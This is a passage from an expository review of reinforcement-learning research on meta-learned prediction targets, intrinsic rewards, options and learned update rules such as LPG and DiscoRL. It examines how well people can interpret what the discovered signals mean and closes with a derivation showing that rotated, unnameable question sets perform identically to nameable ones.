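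Nath and colleagues tested the object-based agent in grid worlds and two video games. In their version of Collect-Objects, a red object is worth 5 and a blue one is worth 10 if the agent picks it up after the red one. A standard agent without GVFs did marginally better than the agents with them when the objects stayed in the same places, but the object-based agent learned much faster than the others when the objects moved after every episode. In a grid with moving obstacles, its lead was small. It also did best on a single level of *CoinRun*, a game about reaching a coin, and earned more on average when every episode used a new game level.

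### What the pictures show

Two sets of pictures support the claim that people can interpret these questions. One shows sample screens next to the part of the image that each slot captured. The slots separated the main objects, but one slot was empty. In this design, the empty slot would still have supplied a GVF with a cumulant.

The other pictures are heatmaps from Collect-Objects. The researchers kept the red and blue objects fixed, placed the agent on each square in turn and colored the square by a GVF's answer. The GVF for each object's slot gave higher answers near that object. Nath and colleagues suggest that the GVFs had learned something like the distance to each object, but they did not measure how closely the answers matched distance. They show no heatmaps for the video games. They also show none for agents without slots, so questions discovered without slots might have produced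 similar maps.

The blue map is easy to misread as answering "How soon will I collect the blue object?" The correct answer to that question depends on what the agent will do, and the agent earns most by fetching the red object first. Suppose that it always does so, that the objects are ten steps apart, and that the cumulant is 1 when the agent collects the blue object. The correct answer is then about 0.91 at the red object, ten steps from the blue one, but only about 0.83 next to the blue object, because the agent still has to walk to the red object and back.

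A map of this question should therefore be brighter near the red object, but it was brighter near the blue one. The question may have been closer to "Am I near the blue object?" Alternatively, the GVF may have learned from stored experience in which the agent still wandered and picked things up in the wrong order. A reader can tell from the map that the prediction has something to do with the blue object, but not exactly what the agent is predicting about it.

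The slots make part of each question readable. Once a person knows that a slot describes the blue object, they know the subject of the question. But the network that turns the slot into a number is as hard to read as any other network, and the meta-gradient does not simplify it. Nath and colleagues adapted the design from an earlier method for explaining an agent's choices, in which people supplied the understandable features, whereas here slot attention supplies them.

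Nath and colleagues note that slot attention relies heavily on color, so two objects of similar color can end up in the same slot. They also note that it can miss objects that are too small or always moving. The GVF would still get a cumulant in these cases, but a person who labeled that cumulant "the blue object" would be wrong.

### Rewards in small worlds

An agent can try to maximize a learned signal as well as predict it. Researchers then call the signal an intrinsic reward, to distinguish it from the reward that defines the task. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) used a meta-gradient to learn such rewards.

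In these experiments, an agent starts each "lifetime" with a random policy, plays many episodes and learns only from the intrinsic reward. A neural network with memory computes this reward from everything that has happened in the lifetime so far, including the task rewards. The meta-gradient changes the network to increase the total task reward over the lifetime. A lifetime can include thousands of policy updates, so the researchers used an unroll length of 5 and a learned estimate of the remaining task reward.

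One of the worlds, Random ABC, is a room of 5 by 5 squares with three objects. Object A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The exact values stay the same for the 50 episodes of a lifetime, and each episode ends when the agent reaches an object. Before presenting their results, Zheng and colleagues write that a good reward should learn to make the agent avoid B, try A and C, and then keep returning to the better one.

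They then added up the learned reward along a path to each object, in a lifetime in which A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. In the first episode, the reward favored A. In the second, it favored whichever of A and C the agent had not yet tried. In the third, it favored A, the better of the two. Paths to B earned a negative reward throughout. This closely matches the description. New agents trained with this reward did nearly as well as a strategy the researchers had written by hand.

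In Empty Rooms, the agent has to find an invisible goal that stays in one place for a lifetime. The learned reward led the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight to it in later episodes. With two standard exploration rewards, the agent kept going elsewhere even after it had found the goal.

In one world, objects A and C were worth 1 and −1 and swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward for the agent's current behavior turned negative. The agent's choices became more random, which helped it switch to the other object quickly. The researchers had not listed this among the things a good reward should learn, so it is some evidence that people can discover something unexpected by inspecting a learned signal. Knowing exactly when the swaps would happen helped them.

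The evidence is weaker for Key-Box, where the agent has to fetch a key before it can open a box. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the reward captured the need for the key, because agents trained with it learned to open boxes and agents trained on the task reward did not. But they show no picture of this reward. It must have led the agents to the key, but it could have done so by rewarding them for picking it up or in some less obvious way.

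The researchers also tested whether the rewards described goals or particular button presses. They gave the reward from Random ABC to new agents whose controls were reversed, so that "left" moved them right and "up" moved them down. They also tried agents that could move diagonally and agents with a different learning algorithm. The reward still helped all of them, while two methods that transferred a learned policy did poorly with reversed controls. These results support describing the reward as "go to A" more strongly than a picture alone could.

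### Why rewards are easier to read

People can interpret an intrinsic reward by watching what an agent does to get it. When an agent only predicts a cumulant, it doesn't act to obtain it, so people have to interpret the cumulant from its numerical values.

The task also constrains a reward more tightly than it constrains a cumulant. Flipping a cumulant in Monsoon World would have left the controller with the same information, but if Zheng and colleagues had flipped the sign of their reward in Random ABC, the agent would have gone to B. The reward has to rank the objects correctly to be useful, so its ranking probably reflects their value in the task.

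Even so, the exact numbers may not mean much, because different rewards can lead to the same best behavior. Rajendran, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *How Should an Agent Practice?*, mention a known family of changes to a reward that are guaranteed to keep the best behavior the same. Their experiment also shows that the meaning of a learned reward can change while the agent learns. They used a corridor of eight squares with trash at the left end and a bin at the right end. The agent earned a task reward for each delivery during "matches" and practiced with a learned reward between them.

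To see what the agent needed to practice at a given stage, Rajendran and colleagues paused its policy and let the practice reward settle. At the first match, the reward was higher toward the right end, whether or not the agent was carrying trash. After 200 matches, when the agent could already make one delivery, the reward was highest at the left end without trash, so the agent would practice going back for more. Both rewards are easy to understand and fit the two stages of learning that the researchers describe. But a person who labeled the signal "go to the bin" at the start would have been wrong later.

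### The same method in a larger world

Two years after their work on discovered questions, Veeriah, Zahavy and colleagues applied meta-gradients to options in *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* (2021). An option is a behavior that lasts for several steps, such as walking to a door. Each option had its own learned reward and learned stopping rule. A separate part of the agent, the manager, chose between options and single actions.

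The training goals were in three rooms of a four-room grid. For each of the four options, the researchers drew an arrow on each square to show where the option would take the agent. Three options each led to one of the rooms with goals. The fourth led to either of two of those rooms, depending on where the agent started, and the manager rarely chose it by the end of training. A person could give the useful options names such as "go to the upper-left room", but the drawings show the behavior that the learned rewards produced, not the rewards themselves.

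The researchers then used the same method in the three-dimensional mazes of DeepMind Lab. There were too many situations to draw a whole option, so they plotted sample paths on a map of the maze. Their descriptions are much vaguer than those for the grid, and they don't give the options similar names. They describe the paths as diverse and good for exploration, and point out one option that went straight to the goal once it was visible. The options still helped new managers learn faster than an agent without options in all four sets of mazes, with better final performance in three.

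### Targets written by a language model

A language model can write a prediction target in words or code, which may seem to make the target readable from the start. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *ProDVI* on simulated robots that learn to walk. They gave GPT-5.5 a description of each robot, including the meaning of every number in its observations. The model first explained how the robot's actions would affect these numbers and then wrote a Python program to predict the next observation.

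Before the robot began to learn, the researchers ran the program on 7 million random combinations of observations and actions. They trained an encoder to predict the program's output, partly reset the encoder's weights, and then let the robot learn as usual. This raised the average score on five tasks after 250,000 steps from 1.05 to 1.33, where 1 is the score of a standard agent. After a million steps the gain was much smaller, from 1.78 to 1.85. Each result is an average over five runs.

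Liu and colleagues also found that the programs did not match the robots' real dynamics. The typical error was 59 percent of the true value for the one-legged Hopper, about 800 percent for HalfCheetah and more than 20 million percent for Humanoid. Percentages exaggerate errors when the true value is near zero, but the researchers conclude that the programs were far off and that accuracy cannot explain the gains.

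A program produced the encoder's training targets, so a programmer can read the code to see exactly what the encoder learned to predict. But the code does not accurately describe how the robot moves, and the programmer could easily assume that it does.

Liu and colleagues think the programs still contained useful information about movement. A network that had first learned from a program made smaller errors on real data than a new network in four of the five tasks, after the same amount of further training. But the new network had no earlier training, so we can't tell how much the content of the code mattered. A fairer comparison would start with a network trained on an arbitrary program, given how well random questions had worked on Atari.

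The programs also depended on someone first naming the parts of the observation. A program can refer to "knee angle" only if the observation has an entry for it. Liu and colleagues leave images to future work. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods for learning in stages, describes the same requirement for rewards written as code.

People can misread a target even when it is a plain English sentence. In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Nasir, James and colleagues trained agents in grid worlds to predict a short text about their position, goal, next subgoal, last action and inventory. The researchers wrote a template for the text and the simulator filled in the blanks, without a language model. On all 15 tasks of medium difficulty, the agents that predicted the text did better than the same agents without it, but both failed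 on the hardest tasks.

One line of the text states whether the last action brought the agent "closer" to its goal. The label is "closer" when the agent's own estimate of future reward has risen by more than a set amount, regardless of distance. An agent that walks away from the goal to fetch something it needs could therefore correctly predict "closer", and a reader who took the word literally would misunderstand the prediction.

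### What readability cost

People could describe these signals because each experiment limited the possible meanings in advance. Slot attention provided five candidate objects, and the corridor had only 16 combinations of position and trash. In Random ABC, the researchers knew which behavior would be best before they looked at the reward. This made the signals easier to read, but it also made it easier for people to see what they expected to see. In a stricter test, people who don't know the expected answer would describe a signal, then use their description to predict what the signal will do in a new situation. None of these researchers reports such a test.

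No one directly measured what is lost by making a signal easier to read while keeping everything else the same. Nath and colleagues came closest. When the agents used their answers as predictive features, the object-based questions did better than questions from a meta-gradient without slots, and handwritten questions did best. In Collect-Objects, the handwritten questions were about reaching the red object and each of the four corridors. The more readable questions were therefore more useful, but the tasks were simple and the researchers understood them well enough to write good questions. The slots also required extra computation.

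Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that some kinds of simplicity reduce performance. On familiar controls, a method that transferred a whole learned policy did better than the learned reward, although its knowledge was less clearly separated into goals and ways of reaching them. A reward network without a memory, which received only the current time step, did much worse. A person could have drawn that simpler reward as a single map of the room, but it could not have favored A in one episode and C in the next, as Random ABC requires.

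## Learned update rules that decide what to predict

The agents with discovered questions learned to predict a cumulant's discounted sum, so people knew how the agent used the cumulant, even though the cumulant itself might be obscure. In Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) and its successor DiscoRL, both from Google DeepMind, a neural network instead processes a stretch of the agent's experience and directly outputs the numbers that the agent should have predicted. Nobody specifies a cumulant, a discount or a target policy for these predictions, and the network doesn't have to produce them.

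The predictions are therefore not strictly GVFs. Unlike GVFs, they may have no fixed correct values, because their targets can depend in complicated ways on the agent's own current predictions. But a meta-gradient still determines what the agent learns to predict, and people still have to work out what the predictions are about. Each system's developers tried to do this, so these are some of the best-examined predictions that no person chose.

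### Thirty numbers without a meaning

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) aims to learn a complete update rule, including what to predict and how to use the predictions. The Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) agent outputs a policy and a vector y of 30 non-negative numbers that add up to 1, like the probabilities of 30 unnamed outcomes.

The agent learns after every 20 steps. The update rule, a network with weights η, works backward through those steps. For each one, it produces a number π̂ for the action the agent took and a target ŷ for the 30 predictions. The agent then changes its own weights θ in the direction

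$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)\right]$$

The first term makes the action more likely if π̂ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The second term moves the predictions toward their target, with a strength set by α_y. D_KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. In a standard agent, π̂ would depend on whether the action turned out better than the value function had predicted, and the target would be an improved estimate of future reward. LPG begins with random weights η, so neither output has these meanings at first.

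LPG uses predictions as inputs to its update rule, whereas the earlier agents used them either to train an encoder or as inputs to the policy. LPG's predictions can therefore influence how the agent's policy changes, but the policy doesn't need them to choose an action.

The rule also receives the reward, the task's discount, the probability of the action the agent chose and a signal that marks the end of an episode. It never receives the observation or the identity of the action. This lets the same rule train an agent in a grid world or on an Atari game, but it restricts what the predictions can be about. A bump sensor, for example, could affect the targets only if bumps were connected with rewards, the ends of episodes or the agent's outputs.

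### Fifteen toy worlds

Oh and colleagues trained the rule on 15 simple environments. In ten of them, the agent moved around a grid and collected objects worth 1 or −1. The other five were chains in which the agent's first action decided whether it would receive 1 or −1 at the end, up to 50 steps later.

The chains help explain why a rule might use y. Suppose a chain has 50 steps and the agent updates on 20 steps at a time. The batch with the first action doesn't contain the final reward, so it doesn't directly show whether that action was good. But the rule could bootstrap, even though nobody wrote bootstrapping into it. It could set one target for states shortly before a reward of 1 and another for states shortly before −1. Once the agent has learned those predictions, the rule can use them to set targets for earlier states. After at least three such rounds, the difference reaches the first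 action, and the rule can give it a positive or negative π̂.

Discovery used 960 agents learning in parallel and about 10 billion steps of experience. The meta-gradient, with an unroll length of 5, changed η to increase the agents' reward. Its objective did not favor predictions that matched true values. Oh and colleagues added terms that discouraged overconfident predictions and very large updates, because training was unstable without them.

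The finished rule did better than A2C, the standard agent from the random-question experiments, on most of the 15 environments. Another version, which had a conventional value function and learned only how to update the policy, was easier to train but did much worse than LPG and not clearly better than A2C. Learning what to predict therefore helped, at least in these environments.

### Recovering values from the predictions

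Oh and colleagues investigated what the predictions meant by keeping an agent's policy fixed in a grid world and letting the rule update only y. They drew a map of the grid for each of the 30 numbers in y. Some maps were bright around objects with positive rewards, and the brightness spread to nearby squares, much as it does on a map of true values.

They then ran a more precise test using a probe, a separate model trained to estimate a known quantity from a network's outputs. Their probe was a small neural network that had to estimate a state's true value from the 30 predictions for that state. The researchers trained it on many grid worlds and tested it on ten others.

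Testing the probe in new grid worlds makes the result much stronger. In a single world, the probe could succeed even if the 30 numbers were arbitrary but different in every square, because it could learn each square's value separately. That would fail in a new world where the objects are in different places, so success there suggests that the rule represents value in a similar way across worlds.

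At a discount of 0.995, which the rule had used when it generated the predictions, the probe's estimates were almost as accurate as those from an ordinary value function. Oh and colleagues also trained probes to estimate values at lower discounts, down to 0.9. Probes that used the 30 predictions estimated these values well too, while probes that used the ordinary value function did much worse.

A single value at a discount of 0.995 can't distinguish a large, distant reward from a smaller, immediate one. A reward of 1 that arrives 101 steps from now contributes 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61, the same as a reward of 0.61 on the next step. A second value at a discount of 0.9 distinguishes them, because the distant reward contributes only about 0.00003 to it, while the immediate one still contributes 0.61.

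The comparison was therefore somewhat uneven, because one probe received 30 numbers and the other received one. A fairer baseline would have been 30 ordinary value functions with different discounts, or 30 predictions from a rule with random weights. The results show that LPG's predictions contain values at several horizons, but not that they contain more than other vectors of the same size would.

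The rule may not use all this information. According to the paper's appendix, a small network first compresses each 30-number vector into a single number, and the main part of the rule receives only that number. One number leaves little room for separate values at several discounts. The probe's success at a discount of 0.9 shows what a reader can extract from the predictions, which may be more than the rule uses to update the policy.

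Finally, Oh and colleagues tested whether the predictions had a fixed answer. They started from two different random sets of predictions and applied the same rule to both. The two sets became almost identical, on average over 128 grid worlds. LPG has no mathematical guarantee of this, unlike ordinary temporal-difference learning in such simple worlds. But the result suggests that, while the policy stays fixed, the rule defines something like a question, even though the only exact statement of that question is the rule itself.

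### From grid worlds to Atari

Oh and colleagues then used the rule, with η fixed, to train new agents on 57 Atari games. They had chosen the rule and its settings based on results on two of the games, *Breakout* and *Boxing*. The agents beat the human reference score on 14 games. They did worse than A2C overall but better on a few games, such as *Tutankham*. Rules discovered in more toy environments did well on more Atari games, and the chains helped particularly.

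This is impressive for a rule that had never processed a game's score or trained an agent on images that complex, but it doesn't show what the predictions meant on Atari. The maps, probes and convergence tests were all in grid worlds, where the researchers could calculate true values and compare them with y. Nobody checked whether the predictions represented value on Atari too. They may have, and the agents could hardly have learned so much if the predictions had been useless.

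### DiscoRL

Five years later, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published a much larger version of the idea in *Nature*, with a summary on the project page *disco rl*. DiscoRL's update rule is again a neural network, called the meta-network, which starts with random weights. It uses the agent's outputs and rewards to set the targets for the policy and the discovered predictions.

DiscoRL's agent has more outputs than LPG's. Luo's study of the released code, *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), lists a policy, 600 discovered predictions, further outputs that depend on which action the agent might take, and a conventional value prediction. Like the discovered predictions, some of the action-dependent outputs have no assigned meaning, while others predict the agent's policy. In one respect, DiscoRL leaves less to discovery than LPG, because people decided that its agent should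 also learn conventional values.

Discovery used hundreds of agents in parallel, each in its own environment. Every agent learned with the same meta-network, and the meta-gradient changed the network to improve their performance. The researchers discovered two main rules:

| Rule | Environments used for discovery | Benchmarks new to the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
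| Disco103 | The same games, plus ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

ProcGen is a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30 is a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks, which brings the total to 103. Crafter is a survival game, NetHack is a notoriously difficult dungeon game, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes. Even with a rule already trained on other games, each agent still had to learn these games from scratch, and the rule no longer changed as it did so.

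Luo reports that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's specialized chips. LPG had needed about a day on 16 cores of an earlier generation, so the newer rule took about 320 times as many core-hours. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), which follows the same procedure on a small scale, discovering the best Disco57 rule took about 600 million steps of experience per game, or 34.2 billion in total.

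On Atari, Disco57 reached a score of 13.86, according to a reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an interquartile mean, which averages the results after dropping the lowest and highest quarters, on a scale where 1 is the human reference score. It was higher than the score of any earlier hand-designed update rule. But the meta-gradient had optimized the rule on these same 57 games, so the rule could have adapted to Atari even though the agents were new.

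The other benchmarks are a better test of whether the rule is generally useful. The *Nature* paper reports that Disco57 outperformed published methods on ProcGen, and that its NetHack score would have come third in a 2021 competition with more than 40 teams. Disco103 reached human level on Crafter and came close to the best result on Sokoban. More varied environments generally led to a better rule, as with LPG.

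In a commentary in *Nature*, Lehman (2025) calls the ability to handle new problems impressive, but points out how much people had decided in advance. The researchers had to define a space of possible rules large enough to include good ones and smooth enough for a meta-gradient to search. Lehman concludes that this effectively rules out truly different conceptions of reinforcement learning, which would need new human ideas. The predictions were limited in a similar way. People decided that there would be a vector and that the agent would learn by moving it toward a target, so the meta-gradient determined only what the target should be.

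### What made the predictions change

On their project page, Oh and colleagues claim that the predictions capture "novel semantics" and identify important features of upcoming events, such as large rewards and the policy's future entropy. Entropy measures how undecided the agent is between its actions. With four actions, it is highest, at about 1.39, when each has a probability of 25 percent. It drops to about 0.17 when one has a probability of 97 percent and the others 1 percent each. Low future entropy therefore means that the agent will soon strongly prefer one action.

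The *Nature* paper bases this claim on several analyses of Disco57. The first tracked when the predictions became more confident during a game, meaning more concentrated on a few of the possible outcomes. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, confidence often rose shortly before a large reward. In *Breakout*, it often rose before the agent had a strong preference between actions. These examples are suggestive, but other things also change just before a large reward, such as the player's distance from whatever is worth the points.

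In the second analysis, the researchers calculated how much a small change in each part of the screen image would alter the predictions, the policy and the value function. In *Beam Rider*, a shooting game with approaching enemies, the discovered predictions were most sensitive to distant enemies, the policy to nearby ones, and the value function to the scoreboard.

The difference fits the idea that the predictions are about somewhat later events, since a distant enemy doesn't yet require a shot but soon will. But a prediction that is sensitive to an enemy could be about many things, including when the enemy will reach the agent, how soon the agent will score, or whether the agent will have to move.

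The value function shows that a sensitivity map can be a poor guide to what a question means. We know that its question is about future reward because people wrote it. The scoreboard shows past points, which the agent apparently used to help predict future ones. Someone who had only the sensitivity map might have concluded that the value function was about reading numbers at the edge of the screen.

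### A comparison of probes

The third analysis used probes, as the study of LPG had. The researchers collected data from DiscoRL agents and trained new networks to predict several quantities from either the discovered predictions, the policy or the value function. These networks estimated upcoming large rewards and future policy entropy better from the discovered predictions than from the policy or the value function.

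This is the main evidence for the project page's claim. One strength of the comparison is that it uses the policy and value function, the standard outputs of a reinforcement learning agent. If a probe could recover future entropy equally well from them, there would be little reason to think the discovered predictions had added anything.

But the standard outputs are also much smaller. An Atari agent has at most 18 actions, so its policy is no more than 18 probabilities, and an ordinary value estimate is a single number. The discovered predictions contain hundreds of numbers, all from a network that has learned to play the game. Even 600 random combinations of that network's internal features might give a probe more information than 18 probabilities can. Zheng and colleagues' random questions had shown that a large enough collection of arbitrary numbers can contain a lot of information about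 an agent's situation.

A useful control would therefore be a vector of the same size, computed from the same agent's internal features with random weights. If probes did just as well with that vector, the information would already have been in the agent's network, and the meta-network's targets would explain less of the probes' success. If the probes did much worse, that would be good evidence that the learned rule had trained the predictions to carry specific information.

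The two quantities are also closely related to the meta-network's inputs, which include the rewards and the policy, so its targets could easily draw on them. The agent is separately trained to predict its own policy, so some information about future entropy may reach the discovered predictions through the network they share. The result is still interesting, because the agent had to predict these quantities from the current screen, but it is less surprising than if a probe had recovered the number of enemies left in a level, for example.

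### Information about a reward and predictions of it

Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that a discovered prediction is about large rewards. Suppose a robot learns to predict how bright its surroundings will be over the next minute, and its charger is in the brightest room of the building. A probe might use this prediction to estimate very accurately whether the robot will soon reach the charger, even though the prediction is about brightness.

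When someone moves the charger to a dark hallway, the brightness prediction remains correct, but the probe starts to fail. A prediction about charging would instead have become wrong after the move, and further learning would have changed it to fit the new location.

The cumulant of a general value function (GVF) specifies what the prediction is about. The closest equivalent in DiscoRL is the way the meta-network computes its targets, so a researcher would have to test what a prediction depends on. They could take a recorded stretch of play, change only the size of one reward, and see whether the targets for earlier states change. If they do, the prediction depends directly on reward. If the targets change only when enemies or other parts of the game change too, the connection to reward may be indirect.

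Oh and colleagues used this kind of intervention to test whether DiscoRL bootstraps. They altered the predictions that the meta-network received for later time steps and measured how much the targets for an earlier step changed. The effect was strong, so DiscoRL, like LPG, had discovered a form of bootstrapping.

They also trained an agent on *Ms. Pac-Man* with the predictions replaced by zeros in the meta-network's inputs. Performance fell substantially when they did this only for calculating the prediction targets, and fell further when they did it for all targets, including the policy's. This suggests that, besides improving the agent's encoder, the predictions help the meta-network determine how the policy should change. The test may exaggerate their importance somewhat, since the meta-network had never been trained to work without them. A rule discovered without such predictions might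 have done the same job another way.

These experiments show a more direct role for the predictions than in Veeriah and colleagues' agent, where the predictions were used only to train the encoder. There is good evidence that DiscoRL's predictions anticipate certain events and that the update rule relies on these predictions. A person could reasonably describe them as "something about what will soon matter", but this summarizes the probe results without specifying the correct prediction for a given screen, as a readable question would.

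### A rule with a memory

Luo notes that the original analysis of prediction semantics and bootstrapping covered only Disco57, the earlier rule. The weights that Oh and colleagues released are those of Disco103. The same procedure produced both rules, so their predictions may well be similar, but nobody has examined Disco103's predictions in this way.

Luo's own study examines the Disco103 meta-network's memory, a part of the rule that makes its predictions harder to interpret. This memory persists from one update to the next throughout an agent's training, so the same stretch of play can lead to different updates early and late in training, even if the agent's weights are identical.

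To find out whether this memory matters, Luo used *Catch*, a small game in which the player catches a falling ball. Luo multiplied the rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 and counted an agent as successful if its score got 80 percent of the way from random play to the best possible score. The rule succeeded across the whole range with its memory intact, but only with rewards at their normal size or larger when Luo reset the memory to zero after every update.

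In another test, Luo gave new agents a rule's memory from training an earlier agent. The new agents received rewards at a thousandth of normal size. With a memory from training on rewards a thousand times normal size, they scored 0.53 on average if the memory could keep changing. They scored 0.02 if Luo restored the old memory after each update. With a memory from training on rewards as small as their own, they scored about 0.9 in both cases.

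Luo concludes that learning history helps the rule adapt to different reward sizes, and that an unsuitable history does more damage if the rule can't revise it. People trying to interpret the predictions therefore can't rely only on the meta-network's fixed weights, because what the agent is learning to predict also depends on the memory, which changes during training. Luo did not test whether the predictions changed meaning, so the shifts may affect only the size of the policy updates.

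The study also provides a partial check on DiscoRL's performance. The released rule learned several small games well. In a version of *Catch* that never restarts, it scored 0.94, against 0.77 for DQN, a standard agent that learns the value of each action. In another continuing task, DQN scored 0.96 and the released rule 0.73. All 30 of Luo's attempts to learn the Atari game *Pong* failed. After a million steps, the first layer of the agent's network was completely inactive on a set of test images, which suggests a problem with the setup and not necessarily with the rule. No independent group seems to have reproduced the main Atari result.

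### Predictions that stopped distinguishing anything

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tests Disco103 in a setting it was not optimized for. Agents had to cooperate with partners that were also learning, in simulated robot tasks and a cooking game. A partner that changes its behavior also changes what will happen next, so predictions that were right earlier in training can become wrong.

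Luo and Li report that the discovered predictions drifted toward maximum entropy, where all possible outcomes have nearly the same probability whatever the agent observes. A probe can't recover much from these predictions, because the prediction vector just before a large reward hardly differs from the vector in any other state. We therefore can't assume that a DiscoRL rule will always produce predictions as informative as Disco57's were on Atari.

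Luo and Li also found that this part of the agent still helped keep the policy from settling too early on a narrow set of actions. If so, the predictions were useful even though they carried little information. The finding needs confirmation, particularly because the reported entropy is higher than a single set of 600 probabilities can have. They may have added up the entropies of several sets or measured the entropy incorrectly.

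The number 600 seems to have little to do with how many things an agent needs to predict. *GREMLIN* still uses 600 predictions for agents that observe only 33 numbers and choose between four actions. The agents' network reduces each observation to 64 features before producing its outputs. If the 600 predictions are computed directly from those features, as seems likely, they can't represent 600 independent facts about the game, so a person couldn't find a separate meaning for each one.

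### Rules in a form people can read

An update rule can be a graph of simple operations that computes a loss, rather than a neural network. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for rules in this form. The search rediscovered temporal-difference learning when it started from scratch on simple tasks. Starting from DQN, it found two modified rules that also worked well on new tasks, including Atari games.

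People could analyze those rules, and the researchers noticed that the rules behaved like recent methods for keeping an agent from overestimating values. The researchers also didn't need a probe to find out what the agent was predicting, because the search covered only agents that learn values, so the meaning of the prediction was largely settled in advance. The search changed how the agent learned to predict much more than what it predicted.

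*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of discovering rules, including neural networks and code proposed by language models. Lehman also suggests that language models could explore a wider range of ideas than a meta-gradient, which improves one rule through many small steps. If the rule were written in code, a programmer could see exactly how the agent calculates the target for a prediction. But if that target depended on the agent's other predictions, the programmer might still need experiments like Oh and colleagues' to find out what the predictions had come to represent.

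## Why optimization need not prefer questions people can name

Across the discovery methods, optimization favored predictions that helped the agent, whether or not people could name them. The agents in Monsoon World found questions that an expert would not have asked, and nobody could say what each of DiscoRL's predictions was about.

Optimization might still favor nameable questions, since keys, doors and enemies have names partly because they matter to anyone playing the game. But for a common type of agent, one can show that a set of nameable questions and a set of obscure mixtures of them lead to exactly the same performance.

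### Rotating two questions

The derivation that follows is original here, although Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, prove closely related results.

Suppose an agent has to pick up a key and then reach a door. One cumulant, k, is 1 on the step when the agent picks up the key and 0 otherwise. Another, d, does the same for the door. Now draw k and d as the two axes of a graph and turn the axes by 45 degrees. The readings on the new axes are a scaled sum and a scaled difference:

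$$a = \frac{k + d}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad b = \frac{d - k}{\sqrt 2}$$

When the agent picks up the key, a is 0.71 and b is −0.71. When it reaches the door, both are 0.71. No information is lost, because (a − b)/√2 equals k and (a + b)/√2 equals d. "Key or door" is an acceptable name for a, but b is negative for the key and positive for the door, and at most rotation angles neither signal has a short description. For example, a 20-degree rotation gives 0.94k + 0.34d and 0.94d − 0.34k.

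To see why the agent learns equally well from either pair, write x for the encoder's features at one step and x′ for its features at the next. Each answer is a weighted sum of the features, and its weights are called a head. Stack the heads as the rows of a table W and the cumulants in a list u. If all the questions share one discount γ and one target policy, the temporal-difference errors are

$$\delta = u + \gamma W x' - W x.$$

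When the agent reduces the sum of the squared errors, its features x move in the direction Wᵀδ, the sum of each error times its head's weights. Each head's weights change in proportion to that head's error times x.

Let R be any rotation, so that RᵀR is the identity, and replace u by Ru and W by RW. The errors become Rδ, and the direction for the features becomes

$$(RW)^\top (R\delta) = W^\top R^\top R\,\delta = W^\top \delta,$$

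the same as before. The heads' updates rotate too, so the new heads are still R times the old ones after the step, and the same reasoning applies to the next step. The encoder therefore goes through the same sequence of weights in both cases. The policy and the value function receive the same features, the agent earns the same rewards, and the main-task loss is the same however many updates the meta-gradient includes.

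In the key and door example, the push on a feature is the same before and after the turn. Suppose the errors are 0.6 for the key and 0.2 for the door, and one feature has a weight of 1 in the key's head and 0.5 in the door's. The push on that feature is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. After the turn, the errors are 0.57 and −0.28 and the weights are 1.06 and −0.35, so the push is 0.6 + 0.1, again 0.7.

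The two agents must also start with matching heads, which happens automatically if the heads start at zero. If every weight is instead drawn at random from the same normal distribution, the rotated heads are as likely as the original ones, so neither set of questions does better on average.

Task performance therefore can't distinguish the pair "key" and "door" from the rotated pairs. A discovered set won't necessarily be a mixture, but a question network starts with random weights, and nothing in the main-task loss would line its outputs up with separate events. With 128 cumulants, a rotation has 128 × 127 / 2 = 8,128 angles, and only special combinations of them give each event its own cumulant.

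### What breaks the tie

Real agents don't meet all the conditions. Veeriah and colleagues used heads of the right kind throughout. Their questions shared a discount in Collect-Objects, but each had its own on Atari. If the key's discount is 0.9 and the door's is 0.99, the scaled sum of the two answers isn't the answer to any question with a single discount, so the agent can't replace the original pair of questions with a mixed pair. It can still mix questions that have the same discount, and approximately mix those with similar discounts.

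The question network also passed the cumulants through the arctan function, which keeps them between about −1.57 and 1.57. If two cumulants can both reach 1.5 on the same step, their sum divided by √2 would reach 2.12, which the network can't produce. But if neither ever exceeds 1.1 in size, every rotation of the pair stays within the bounds.

The optimizer can also make the two agents learn differently. Veeriah and colleagues trained the agent with RMSProp, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. In the example, the key's and door's heads would take first steps of about equal size, despite their different errors. The heads of a and b would also take first steps of about equal size, but translated back into keys and doors, those steps would move only the key's head. On Atari, this effect was probably small for the heads, because the researchers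 added a fairly large constant to the divisor and multiplied the auxiliary loss by a very small coefficient. They trained the question network with Adam, which also scales each weight's update separately.

These details can make one set of questions better than another, but the better set need not be the one people can name. For example, giving each question a different discount rules out many mixtures without favoring keys over any other signal.

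A sparsity penalty, which Veeriah and colleagues' outer loop lacked, would favor separate events more directly. Suppose the outer loop added the sum of the absolute values of the cumulants to its loss. On the step when the agent picks up the key, the penalty would be 1 + 0 = 1 for the plain pair and 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42 for the rotated pair. Events that rarely happen together would therefore tend to end up in separate cumulants.

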